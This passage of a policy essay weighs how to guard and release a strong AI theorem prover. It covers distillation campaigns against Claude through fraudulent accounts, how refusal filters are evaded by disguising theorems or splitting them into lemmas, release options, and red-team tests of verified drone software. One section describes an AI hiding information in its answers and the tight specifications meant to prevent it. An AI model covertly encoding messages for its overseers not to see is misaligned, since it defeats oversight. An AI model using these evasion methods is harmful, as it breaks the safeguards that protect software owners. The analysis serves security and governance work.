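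The strictest cap would allow only one bit for each theorem, meaning "proved" or "not proved". The proof checker would run beside the prover, and the owner would never release the proof. Outsiders would then have to trust the owner's checker, which defeats the main purpose of having a proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution, because they convince someone that a statement has a valid proof without revealing that proof. In 2024 cryptographers built such a system for Lean, called zkPi. It could handle only a minority of the theorems in Lean's mathematical library, so it is unlikely to be ready for safety proofs about a power grid.

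These measures could form part of the secure environment that ARIA's original plan required. They are also the strongest reason to think a narrow prover is easier to guard than a general-purpose model, because no chatbot company could adopt them and stay in business.

### Why checked proofs are good training material

The cap is much weaker against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Someone can distil a prover without its weights by using a collection of theorems with proofs, which are the prover's ordinary output.

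The size of the collection need not be large. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba further. Those examples were ordinary text, but they give an idea of the scale. Here is how long various things would take to leave under the 1 GB cap, with proofs of 50,000 bytes each:

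| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| 3.4 million proofs | 170 GB | 170 days |
| 10,750 proofs | 0.54 GB | 13 hours |
| A 50-page training method | 0.00015 GB | 13 seconds |

A cap that delays theft of the weights by almost three years therefore allows a useful training set of proofs to leave in half a day. The 10 MB cap would extend that to 54 days, but the owner would be sending those proofs out intentionally.

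Proofs also make unusually clean training data. The Shanghai researchers had to choose which answers to keep, and researchers at Alibaba, in a separate project, refined and scored GPT-4's answers before training on them. Lean can automatically sort valid proofs from invalid ones, so someone copying a theorem-proving model is unlikely to train their own model on its mistakes.

A long proof can also supply many problems of moderate difficulty. Suppose it has ten intermediate results, and the copier's model can prove each of them with probability 0.6, given the ones before. Its chance of proving the whole theorem unaided along the same lines is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. By the formula in the previous section, a group of four attempts at the whole theorem has only a 2.4% chance of teaching the model anything, compared with 84% for a group of four attempts at one of the intermediate results. The copier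 can take these intermediate results from the published proof, and finding them was the hardest part of proving the theorem.

However, the finished proof doesn't include the failed attempts or the informal reasoning that led the prover to the right idea, so a model that only imitates finished proofs may learn their style without learning how to search for a proof. Still, the earlier test on research mathematics suggests that a few thousand good examples can help a lot with a particular kind of task. It is much more doubtful that they could pass on the ability to prove something like the Riemann hypothesis.

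### Copying through paid access

The best evidence of how companies copy from one another's models concerns chatbots and coding models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other answers |
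| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek ran by far the smallest campaign, but it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is especially useful for training. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Someone copying a prover wouldn't need those grades, because the proof checker already provides the rewards.

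Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, the developers went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. After Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* described a larger, later campaign. In a letter to two American senators, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million conversations between 22 April and 5 June to people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, who used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 conversations a day, which one busy programmer could easily have. To catch the copying, a company has to compare many accounts and look for the same requests made in the same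 way.

Copying may be even harder to notice with a prover. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive requests about one narrow skill, but an honest customer verifying a large program might also send thousands of very similar theorems. The owner could instead sell access only to customers it has met and whose systems it knows, which is more realistic for a prover with a few hundred industrial users than for a chatbot.

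On 8 September the American government made its own accusation. The NSA's *News & Highlights* page announced an advisory from the electronic intelligence agency NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had copied from 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5.

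The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes their wording, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not claim that Beijing gave orders. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. In the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The spokesperson also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies' own reports describe distilling Chinese models. Most of the statement defends the practice and doesn't address the particular accounts and exchanges.

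That defence has some merit, since distillation is legal and common. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that researchers openly describe training on the outputs of American models. The allegations of fake accounts and broken contracts are harder to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic has not published the evidence for that tracing. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips. Still, the accusations are detailed and several accusers agree, so large-scale copying probably took place.

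### How much copying explains

Sources disagree about how much the copying has helped Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington believes copying is the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model improved through distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

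Even some of the accusers' wording leaves room for doubt about how well copied models perform. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A copied model may do well on the kinds of questions its makers collected and badly on others.

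The most informative evidence comes from American companies' efforts to make copying harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. If those safeguards did delay the model, the copying must have been useful. But this rests on one anonymous source, and AI companies miss deadlines for many reasons. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model and claimed that a new design let it match others several times its size. If true, this supports the view that engineering matters too.

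Developers build a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous computing power, and then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he thinks distillation mainly helps with post-training. A company that relies on distillation therefore still needs many chips and a good model of its own to start from.

This matters for provers because reinforcement learning against a proof checker is also a form of post-training. A rival with a strong general model could plausibly train it on another company's proofs to improve its theorem proving. A small group without such a model could start from one that anyone can download, but the resulting prover would probably be much weaker than the original.

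### Defences that work less well for proofs

Companies that sell access to chatbots can ban suspicious accounts, share warnings and hide the model's reasoning. The owner of a prover can do the same. Hiding the reasoning has little effect on customers, because they need only the final proof.

According to The Next Web, the advisory suggests that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. The article objects that an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This defence fails almost completely for proofs, because an altered step normally makes the checker reject the proof, which would alert the customer or copier at once. An owner could still send a valid proof in an awkward form, stripped of helpful names and expanded into tiny steps. It would serve equally well as a certificate and might be harder to learn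 from, but a copier could use his own model to tidy it up.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, July 2026) doubts that the United States can stop distillation at all. That seems too pessimistic for a prover that works privately for a few known customers. It is much closer to the truth once the owner publishes the proofs, because a copier can then download them without an account, and a later ban cannot recover them.

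## Deciding what to keep closed and what to release

An owner who can protect a prover from theft still has to decide what to release. The owner can release the proof checker, the world models, the weights, the training method and the finished proofs each to different people. ARIA, the British funder behind the gatekeeper plan, decided in 2024 which of these to publish and which to guard. A year later it cancelled the guarded part before work on it had begun.

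### ARIA's original division

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gave each part of the programme its own rule:

| Part | What it would produce | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The modelling language, the proof checker and the software around them | Everyone, as open-source code and open-access papers |
| Machine learning | The modelling assistants, the prover and the method for training controllers | Only the laboratory that built them, unless a review approved a release |
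| Applications | Models and controllers for particular industries | Their makers, as ordinary commercial property |

He wanted the tools open partly so that people would adopt them quickly. He also imagined countries and companies using them to check certificates from one another's AI systems. A government is unlikely to trust a rival's certificate if it can't read the checker's code or needs a patent licence to run it.

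The laboratory was to keep its machine-learning weights and most of its concrete ideas about algorithms secret. Staff would sign strict confidentiality agreements and follow rules about their devices. The laboratory would normally keep inventions as trade secrets, since a patent has to describe the invention publicly. Dalrymple's reason for the secrecy was that success would make AI misuse much easier, so the results "must not proliferate irreversibly", at least at first.

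An owner who keeps a model closed can release it later, but one who publishes the weights cannot take them back. Suppose an open release has a 90% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, and a 10% chance of causing damage worth 200. If a year of testing before release would show which case holds, waiting would give up at most 10 in benefits and avoid an expected loss of 20.

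value of releasing now = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70

value of testing first = 0.9 × 90 = 81

Waiting is better than releasing at once, although releasing at once looks worthwhile. The calculation assumes that nobody else releases an equivalent prover during the year. If someone does, the damage happens anyway and the owner gains nothing from the delay. ARIA later changed its mind largely because it stopped believing this assumption.

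### The agreement that was supposed to follow

Dalrymple hoped the programme would eventually persuade the major powers to use their strongest AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. He thought they might agree if the safe route took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn during that time.

His argument came from game theory. In this simplified version with invented numbers, two countries each choose between gatekeepers and racing ahead without them, and the table gives the results for country A:

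| | B uses gatekeepers | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A uses gatekeepers | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

A does best by matching what it expects B to do, whether that is using gatekeepers or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If A thinks B will use gatekeepers with probability p, A should use them when 4p is greater than 3p + 2(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds.

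If the safe route is so slow and unprofitable that the 4 falls to 2.5, racing is better for A whatever B does, even though both countries would prefer 2.5 each to the 2 they get when both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone no longer solves it. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple guessed that most people saw the safe route as taking 30 years and earning 3% of the value of unrestricted AI. He hoped a successful programme would change those estimates to 13 years and 6%.

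Such an agreement would also have made a closed prover more worth guarding, because other strong developers would have been guarding theirs. Without it, an owner can keep its prover closed for years and someone else can still publish a similar one.

### A guarded laboratory for £18 million

In April 2025, ARIA began looking for someone to run the secret part. In its first call for proposals, it offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to plan an organisation over three and a half months. One non-profit would then receive £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027, though ARIA reserved the right to choose nobody.

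ARIA's second call, published in June, required applicants to give at least as much thought to control as to mathematics. They could use up to ten pages for their technical plans and up to forty for the organisation. They also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA excluded companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, though either could set up a separate non-profit with its own board.

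The board's only duty would be to ensure that decisions about building and releasing the technology served humanity at large. The laboratory would have to review every proposed release, including scientific papers, paid access and releases to ARIA's own application teams. A different group of ARIA's researchers would look for weaknesses in the review process.

Several of ARIA's questions would be useful to anyone planning a closed prover. Applicants had to explain how they would stop the non-profit from changing its character later and keep its inventions from passing to a spin-off or successor with other aims. They also had to say how they would get enough computing power without letting the supplier influence their decisions. Limits on outgoing data cannot prevent an owner from losing control of a prover through a legal restructuring.

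The laboratory's budget was a weakness, because the guaranteed £21.6 million would have had to cover two years of research, computing and security. ARIA told applicants to consider the kinds of measures in RAND's report, but a new organisation of this size would have struggled to resist a state agency that can spend $10 million on a single theft.

### Why ARIA cancelled it

In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He had come to think ARIA would probably reject all the applicants, because a dedicated team had become much less valuable. He expected many of the abilities the team would have developed "to come online soon by default". When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the selection immediately, and they stopped it.

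The £18 million went to the open tools. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on these tools, using hard tasks such as verifying a firewall, and that the better models would make the tools more valuable.

His forecast about abilities has held up well. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA cited a test of 12,504 formal specifications in which ordinary AI models had to write both a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a system for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. With EasyProver, Claude Fable 5 later proved nearly all of the industrial software tasks in NTP4VC without special training. A laboratory that began in January 2026 with £18 million would have had trouble staying ahead of such models.

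ARIA then dropped its planned demonstrations in industries such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. It explained on its programme page that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann added in the new thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. In terms of the table above, ARIA no longer expected p to rise above two-thirds in time.

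### Whether open tools answer the misuse worry

The best case for the change is that a secret British prover would have protected nobody once others had similar abilities. It would have added another set of weights to steal, and only one laboratory could have used it to find proofs. The open tools contain no strong model, so someone who downloads the proof checker can check proofs but can't find difficult ones. The tools also help defenders most, because attackers don't need certificates.

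ARIA argues more broadly in its cybersecurity call that if engineers prove code does nothing outside its specification, an attacker who can only send data to the computer has no flaw left to find. The same AI abilities that make attacks cheaper can also produce these verified defences. ARIA doesn't extend the claim to deceived employees, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave the other 60% to 70%.

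The case against the change begins with Dalrymple's worry in 2024 about what people could do with the abilities, whoever developed them. If the abilities arrive by default, so does the misuse, without the board and release reviews he had thought necessary. A developer can sensibly stop building protections for its own model if others will soon make the same abilities widely available, but the risk of misuse remains.

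The open tools could also make the problem slightly worse, because developers can use them to train stronger provers. Once ARIA releases the tools under an open licence, it can't withdraw them or deny them to careless companies or to developers who publish their models' weights. The effect is probably modest, because similar tools are already free, but it is the kind of effect Dalrymple originally wanted to avoid.

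ARIA's statement that events have falsified its hypothesis holds for good provers but not yet for the best ones. Fast progress doesn't make a model openly available, since somebody has to decide to release it. Anyone can now download a prover that does very well on university competition problems, but nobody has published weights as strong as those of the models behind the Riemann proof and the lattice algorithm.

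Cancelling the laboratory was still the right decision, since ARIA had no realistic way to keep these abilities scarce. But it leaves the companies that build general-purpose models to deal with the risk of misuse, and they do not have a board whose only duty is to humanity at large. In the interview, Dalrymple attributed the cancellation to the speed of progress and the falling value of a dedicated team, and did not discuss who would now control the misuse he had warned about. Ammann's list of the programme's open questions includes how institutions can hold the users of such technology to account and reduce its harms.

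ARIA's tools are open by default, but it usefully allows application teams to keep sensitive parts of their work private. A team could publish the language it uses to describe power grids while withholding its description of a particular grid, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

### Four ways to let people use a prover

The owner of a strong prover has four main choices: publish the weights, let the public submit theorems but have the model refuse dangerous ones, serve only approved users, or keep the model private and publish its proofs. Cancelling the prover would not solve the problem, because it has already been built.

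| Choice | Who can misuse it | Who can audit it | Whether the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power | No, because copies remain |
| Public access with refusals | Anyone who can get a harmful request accepted | Anyone can test the service, but only invited people can examine the model | The owner can close the service but can't recover answers |
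| Approved users only | Approved users and anyone who takes over their accounts | Approved users and invited testers | The owner can end access but can't recover answers |
| Published proofs only | Nobody outside can run it, but anyone can use the proofs or train on them | Anyone can check the proofs, but not the model | The owner can stop publishing but can't recall proofs |

Someone may still steal the weights under any of the last three choices. If that happens, everything in the first row applies, except that honest outsiders still can't audit the model.

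### Open-weight provers and how far they lag

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. DeepSeek reported that it proved 49 of 658 formal Putnam problems, or about 7%. Fifteen months later, Mistral's open-weight Leanstral 1.5 reached 87%.

The closed Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had reached 88% in December 2025, so open-weight provers were about seven months behind on this one test. This is a rough estimate of the general lag, because it relies on two models and on problems that the strongest systems have nearly all solved. It does not measure the lag in research mathematics, which may be much longer.

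The lag matters because an open release adds to the danger only until someone else would have released an equivalent prover. If others would release a match in seven months, publishing the weights now gives attackers that capability seven months sooner. Attackers gain almost nothing from a release when an equivalent is already available, and keeping the weights closed then mostly inconveniences honest users. An owner should therefore compare the prover with the best free models just before releasing it, using the kinds of tasks that attackers care about. A prover that is average at Putnam problems but unusually good at lattice cryptography could be well ahead of the free models on those tasks.

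Refusals don't make an open-weight release much safer, because anyone who has the weights can leave out the filter and retrain the model.

Open weights have an advantage for auditing. An outside researcher can repeat the developer's tests on the same model, retrain a copy as an attacker would, and publish the result without asking permission. With a closed prover, only people the owner invites can do this.

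### Why a prover finds it hard to refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic block some abilities in the general-purpose models they offer to the public. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic releases its models in pairs, Fable for general use and Mythos with fewer safeguards.

A refusal system has to recognise a harmful request. Chatbot users often have to explain what they want, and the explanation reveals their intent, but a theorem can be stated without any explanation. For the program that crashes when 3x + 7 = 52, a user could ask the prover to show that no whole number satisfies the equation, and it would return the counterexample x = 15. The request is school algebra, with no sign that the equation came from a program or that the program belongs to someone else.

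Real requests would be longer and might reveal more, since a formal description of a well-known browser is easy to recognise. But a user can rename everything in it, and can also split the problem into twenty lemmas and send them from different accounts. Each lemma may be harmless by itself and useful in honest work.

A strict filter avoids some of these mistakes by refusing more requests, but some of those requests come from defenders. Saebo and colleagues found strict filters in most closed models. With a filter that strict, a programmer could not use a prover to find out why her own program fails its specification, which is one of the main reasons to have a prover.

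So the owner would have to judge the user more than the theorem. That leads to approved access.

### Approved users

OpenAI limits access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A prover's natural customers would be companies that run power grids, make medical devices or maintain widely used software. The prover's owner could check the identity of these companies and ask for evidence that they own the systems they want to verify.

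Suppose 1,000 organisations apply to use the prover and ten intend to misuse it. If the owner's checks catch nine of the ten but also wrongly reject 10% of the honest applicants, the owner admits 891 honest organisations and one that intends misuse.

honest applicants accepted = 990 × 0.9 = 891

dishonest applicants accepted = 10 × 0.1 = 1

The checks remove 90% of the dishonest applicants, but the one who passes gets the full prover, without the refusals that a public version would have. The owner also turns away 99 honest organisations. These would probably include small ones with unusual paperwork that may need the prover most, such as volunteers who maintain software that millions of people use.

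Approval works better if the owner also limits what each customer can do. For example, a pump manufacturer's account could accept only theorems about the manufacturer's own registered programs. To use the account against someone else, an attacker would have to take it over and disguise the target as a pump controller. Such limits would be impractical for a general chatbot, whose customers want to ask about many subjects, but reasonable for a prover.

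The owner can close an account at any time, but the customer will still know about any flaws they have already found. The owner should therefore keep a record of every theorem and answer, so that if it later learns a customer was dishonest, it can at least warn the people whose software that customer was studying. The record would need as much protection as the weights.

### Publishing the proofs and keeping the model

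OpenAI took the most restrictive of the four routes in October 2026. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model that also produced its Navier–Stokes solution. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

The release shows how much other people can gain from a model they can't use. Mathematicians can check the formal proofs and build on the theorems. But they can't tell from the manuscripts how many problems the model failed to solve, how much each success cost, or whether the model is also good at breaking encryption.

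Releasing results while keeping the weights closed lets the owner review each result before anyone else sees it, which is impossible if it publishes the weights. But at a day per manuscript, reviewing 722 manuscripts would take one expert working 220 days a year more than three years. The owner could sort them by subject and devote most of the time to the few that involve cryptography or the security of real software.

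A sensible rule for safety work would be to publish proofs that a system is safe but withhold counterexamples until the system's maintainers have fixed it. Even a proof of safety reveals the assumptions it depends on, so a company running a water plant might prefer to show the proof only to its regulator. Publishing proofs also makes it easier to distill the model that wrote them by training another model on its output.

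ARIA's cancelled laboratory would have worked much like this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use safely inside a containment vessel. The AI stays inside and produces software or small neural networks with proofs about them, and only the proven products come out.

He has also thought about an AI that might hide information in its answers. According to the show's introduction, he would specify each problem so tightly, with perhaps fifty tie-breaking rules, that only one answer is correct. For example, if a question asks for the two prime factors of 8051, the AI can answer "83, 97" or "97, 83", and its choice of order can carry one bit of hidden information. Ten such answers could carry ten bits. Asking for the smaller factor first removes that choice, so the order can't carry any hidden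 information.

This is harder for proofs, because one theorem normally has many valid proofs. The owner could release only the answer, but outsiders would then have to trust the owner's proof checker. Writing a specification with only one solution also takes work, and for some problems nobody may know how to do it. According to the show, Dalrymple estimates that such answers could eventually support 5% to 12% of economic output. That would be a huge market, but most uses of AI would fall outside it.

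### The case for open weights and the case for restriction

Supporters of open weights can argue that limiting access to approved users would leave out some defenders. A hospital may not be allowed to send the code of its medical devices to an AI company, but it can run a downloaded prover on its own computers. A small country may not want the safety of its grid to depend on an American company's list of approved customers. An open prover also keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or changes its policy. And a safety certificate is more convincing if a regulator can use the same prover to look for gaps in the assumptions.

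The main argument for restriction is that nobody can correct a mistake. If researchers discover a month after the release that the prover can break a common encryption scheme, attackers already have it. A second argument is that defenders need time. Suppose a new prover could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with exclusive access repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. With a lead of seven months, the number left when attackers get an equivalent is:

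1,000 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 210

If the owner publishes the weights on the first day, attackers and defenders start with all 1,000 flaws unrepaired. Delaying release gives defenders a lead, but it is useful only if they have access to the prover and repair the flaws. If the owner keeps the prover entirely private and repairs nothing, all 1,000 flaws remain seven months later. Seven months is also far too short to replace an encryption standard.

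Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, argued in July 2026 that developers cannot practically prevent misuse by skilled users. The example of the disguised equation supports his argument. A skilled attacker knows how to remove the suspicious parts of a request so that it looks like an honest engineer's work. The attacker can also do much of the work with a free model and use the restricted one for only a few difficult steps.

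Refusals are a weaker safeguard for provers than for chatbots. They work best against people who don't know how to disguise a request, and those people would gain little from a prover anyway. Experts looking for unknown flaws or new attacks on encryption would gain the most, and they are also the most likely to get past the refusals. An owner worried about a prover's strongest abilities should therefore not rely on public access with refusals.

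Rescorla's argument is much weaker against the stricter choices. A skilled user can disguise a theorem, but that doesn't help him if he has no access to the model. Approved access also gives him a reason not to misuse the model, since the owner knows who he is. The argument also doesn't show that open weights are harmless. If skilled misuse can't be prevented once people have access, that is a reason to be careful about who gets access to an unusually strong prover.

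Open weights are the best choice for a prover no better than those already freely available, because restricting it would burden defenders without stopping attackers. Approved access is better for a prover that is clearly ahead in finding software flaws, provided that the owner quickly gives access to the people who maintain important software. The case for publishing only selected results is strongest for a prover that may be able to break encryption, since fixing the affected systems would take years. Each choice should have a review date, because a prover that is far ahead today may be ordinary in a year.

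Governments could extend the lead by agreeing to ban open release of the most dangerous abilities. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, Dalrymple now thinks a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development is out of reach, but that one against misuse is still possible. It would keep the most advanced abilities behind filters instead of releasing them as open weights. Each side would give up less under a misuse deal because it could keep building stronger models, and both would suffer if criminals had those models. The deal would still have to cover every country with a strong developer, and its filters would have the same trouble with disguised theorems as a company's own.

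### Whether the law treats provers separately

The main AI laws in Europe and California have no special category for theorem provers. They classify models by how general they are and how much computation went into training them, and a narrow prover can score low on both.

The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models as those that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A prover that can only write Lean may fall outside this definition, and so outside the Act's rules for these models. The strictest of those rules, including duties to assess serious risks and protect the model against theft, apply when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also applies only to models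 designed for general use.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Leanstral uses 6 billion parameters at a time, so a prover of that design would reach the European threshold at:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 6 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 280 trillion tokens, far more text than developers normally use for a model of this size. Reinforcement learning adds computation that the rule doesn't count, and a small prover could become very good at cryptanalysis without coming near the threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this would help only if the Commission recognised the danger and the prover counted as general-purpose.

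European law exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free licence from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. An American export rule of January 2025 would have gone further by restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempting open-weight models. The American government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

American export controls on cryptography come closest to covering a dangerous prover, because they include software designed or modified to defeat encryption. They might cover a prover trained specifically for cryptanalysis, but probably not one that turned out to be good at it after training on ordinary mathematics, even though a thief could use both in the same way. It is therefore almost entirely up to the owner of a narrow prover to decide what to release.

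## Weighing the guarantees against the risk of theft and misuse

A strong prover is worth building if its proofs would prevent more harm than a thief could cause with it. Nobody has measured either amount of harm. The best evidence of the benefit comes from software that people verified mostly by hand, at great expense, and then let professional hackers attack.

### The HACMS attack exercises

In the 2010s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programme's researchers rewrote the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The programme's attackers, known as the red team, could read all the source code and design documents but had no physical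 access to the vehicles. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The red team came from the research firm Draper and the security-testing company AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress With Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

The red team first spent six weeks on the original software and found serious flaws in every vehicle. They commanded the quadcopter to ignore its operator while it was in the air, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that in 2013 they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

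The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved three things about the result:

- Attacks that exploit memory errors cannot work.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

The last proof does not rule out jamming, because a jammed message never arrives. The red team got another six weeks and could not break in.

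For their next, harder test, the researchers put an ordinary Linux system with a camera program in one compartment of the quadcopter's computer, because real vehicles contain old software that nobody has verified. They isolated the compartment from everything else with seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness. Then they gave the red team full administrator rights inside the compartment. The red team destroyed the camera program during a flight but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flying.

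In February 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its main mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew its route safely, and the safety pilot aboard never touched the controls.

DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2021 and invited people to attack it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how a red team took over a conventional quadcopter through its camera, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it back to their base. The HACMS version resisted attack. Gernot Heiser (2021) declared the hackers comprehensively defeated, but he is one of seL4's developers and so not a neutral judge.

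DARPA (2025) still maintained that nobody had hacked the system. That record is impressive, but it covers only the people who tried. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) argues that one type of attack threatens the HACMS approach. The red team also had only six weeks and no strong AI prover, whereas on RAND's scale a leading state agency might assign 100 people for a year.

Even an attacker with a prover would have to look for something the proofs leave out, such as the hardware, the radio link or secrets that leak through a program's timing. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also states that no single theorem covers the security of the whole vehicle. The kernel has a proof, but the argument connecting that proof to the safety of the flight is partly informal.

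### What hand-made proofs cost

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it and eleven more proving it correct, and that the proof is about 480,000 lines long. At that rate, proving ten million lines of code correct would take 11,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

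The compiler CompCert, which translates C programs into machine instructions, took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that it was easier partly because its developers could briefly describe a correct compiler (the translated program must behave like the original), whereas a correct kernel takes many pages to describe. People would still have to write these descriptions if they used an AI prover.

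CompCert also did well in testing. John Regehr and his colleagues used random programs to find 325 bugs in various C compilers. The few in CompCert were in a part its developers had not yet verified and in its description of the hardware. The researchers found no errors in the part the proof covered, after about six years of processor time.

Engineers can protect a system without verifying all of it. On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers first ran the existing software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, a step that added no security by itself. They then split the software into isolated compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most critical compartments in a safer language. The camera software remained ordinary and probably vulnerable, but it ran in its own compartment. A prover might therefore secure a large share of the world's systems while verifying only a little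 of their code, but only where isolating the parts is enough to keep the system safe.

### ARIA's defending and attacking teams

HACMS used human provers and attackers. ARIA, which Ammann says took HACMS as its proof of principle, is now paying for a similar contest in which both sides use AI. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the budget at £20 million. The paper suggests targets such as operating systems, browsers, and components that protect a network's boundary and can be added to existing equipment.

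Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the terms of the first call, from May 2026. ARIA planned to pay three to six defending teams between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. One independent attacking team would get £2 million to £3 million. In each eight-week sprint, the attackers have to test every defending team's system and write a report.

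The official start was 1 September, so a team that began on time would have finished its first sprint in late October. Innovate UK Business Connect also advertised a later round for defending teams, with applicants due to be told the outcome by 30 November. Any early results will therefore reflect a few weeks of work on a few components, which is too little to support strong conclusions either way.

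The contest could still provide the most useful evidence yet, because an attacking team with strong AI tools is a fair stand-in for someone who has stolen a prover. An owner would learn more from the results if the attackers had models that were as strong as the defenders' and did not refuse requests. ARIA could also publish how long each defending team took and which assumptions the attackers broke. This information would show how quickly defenders can use a prover and how much harm its proofs prevent, both of which anyone weighing the decision now has to guess.

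### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal descriptions of the physical world are far too rough to support strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

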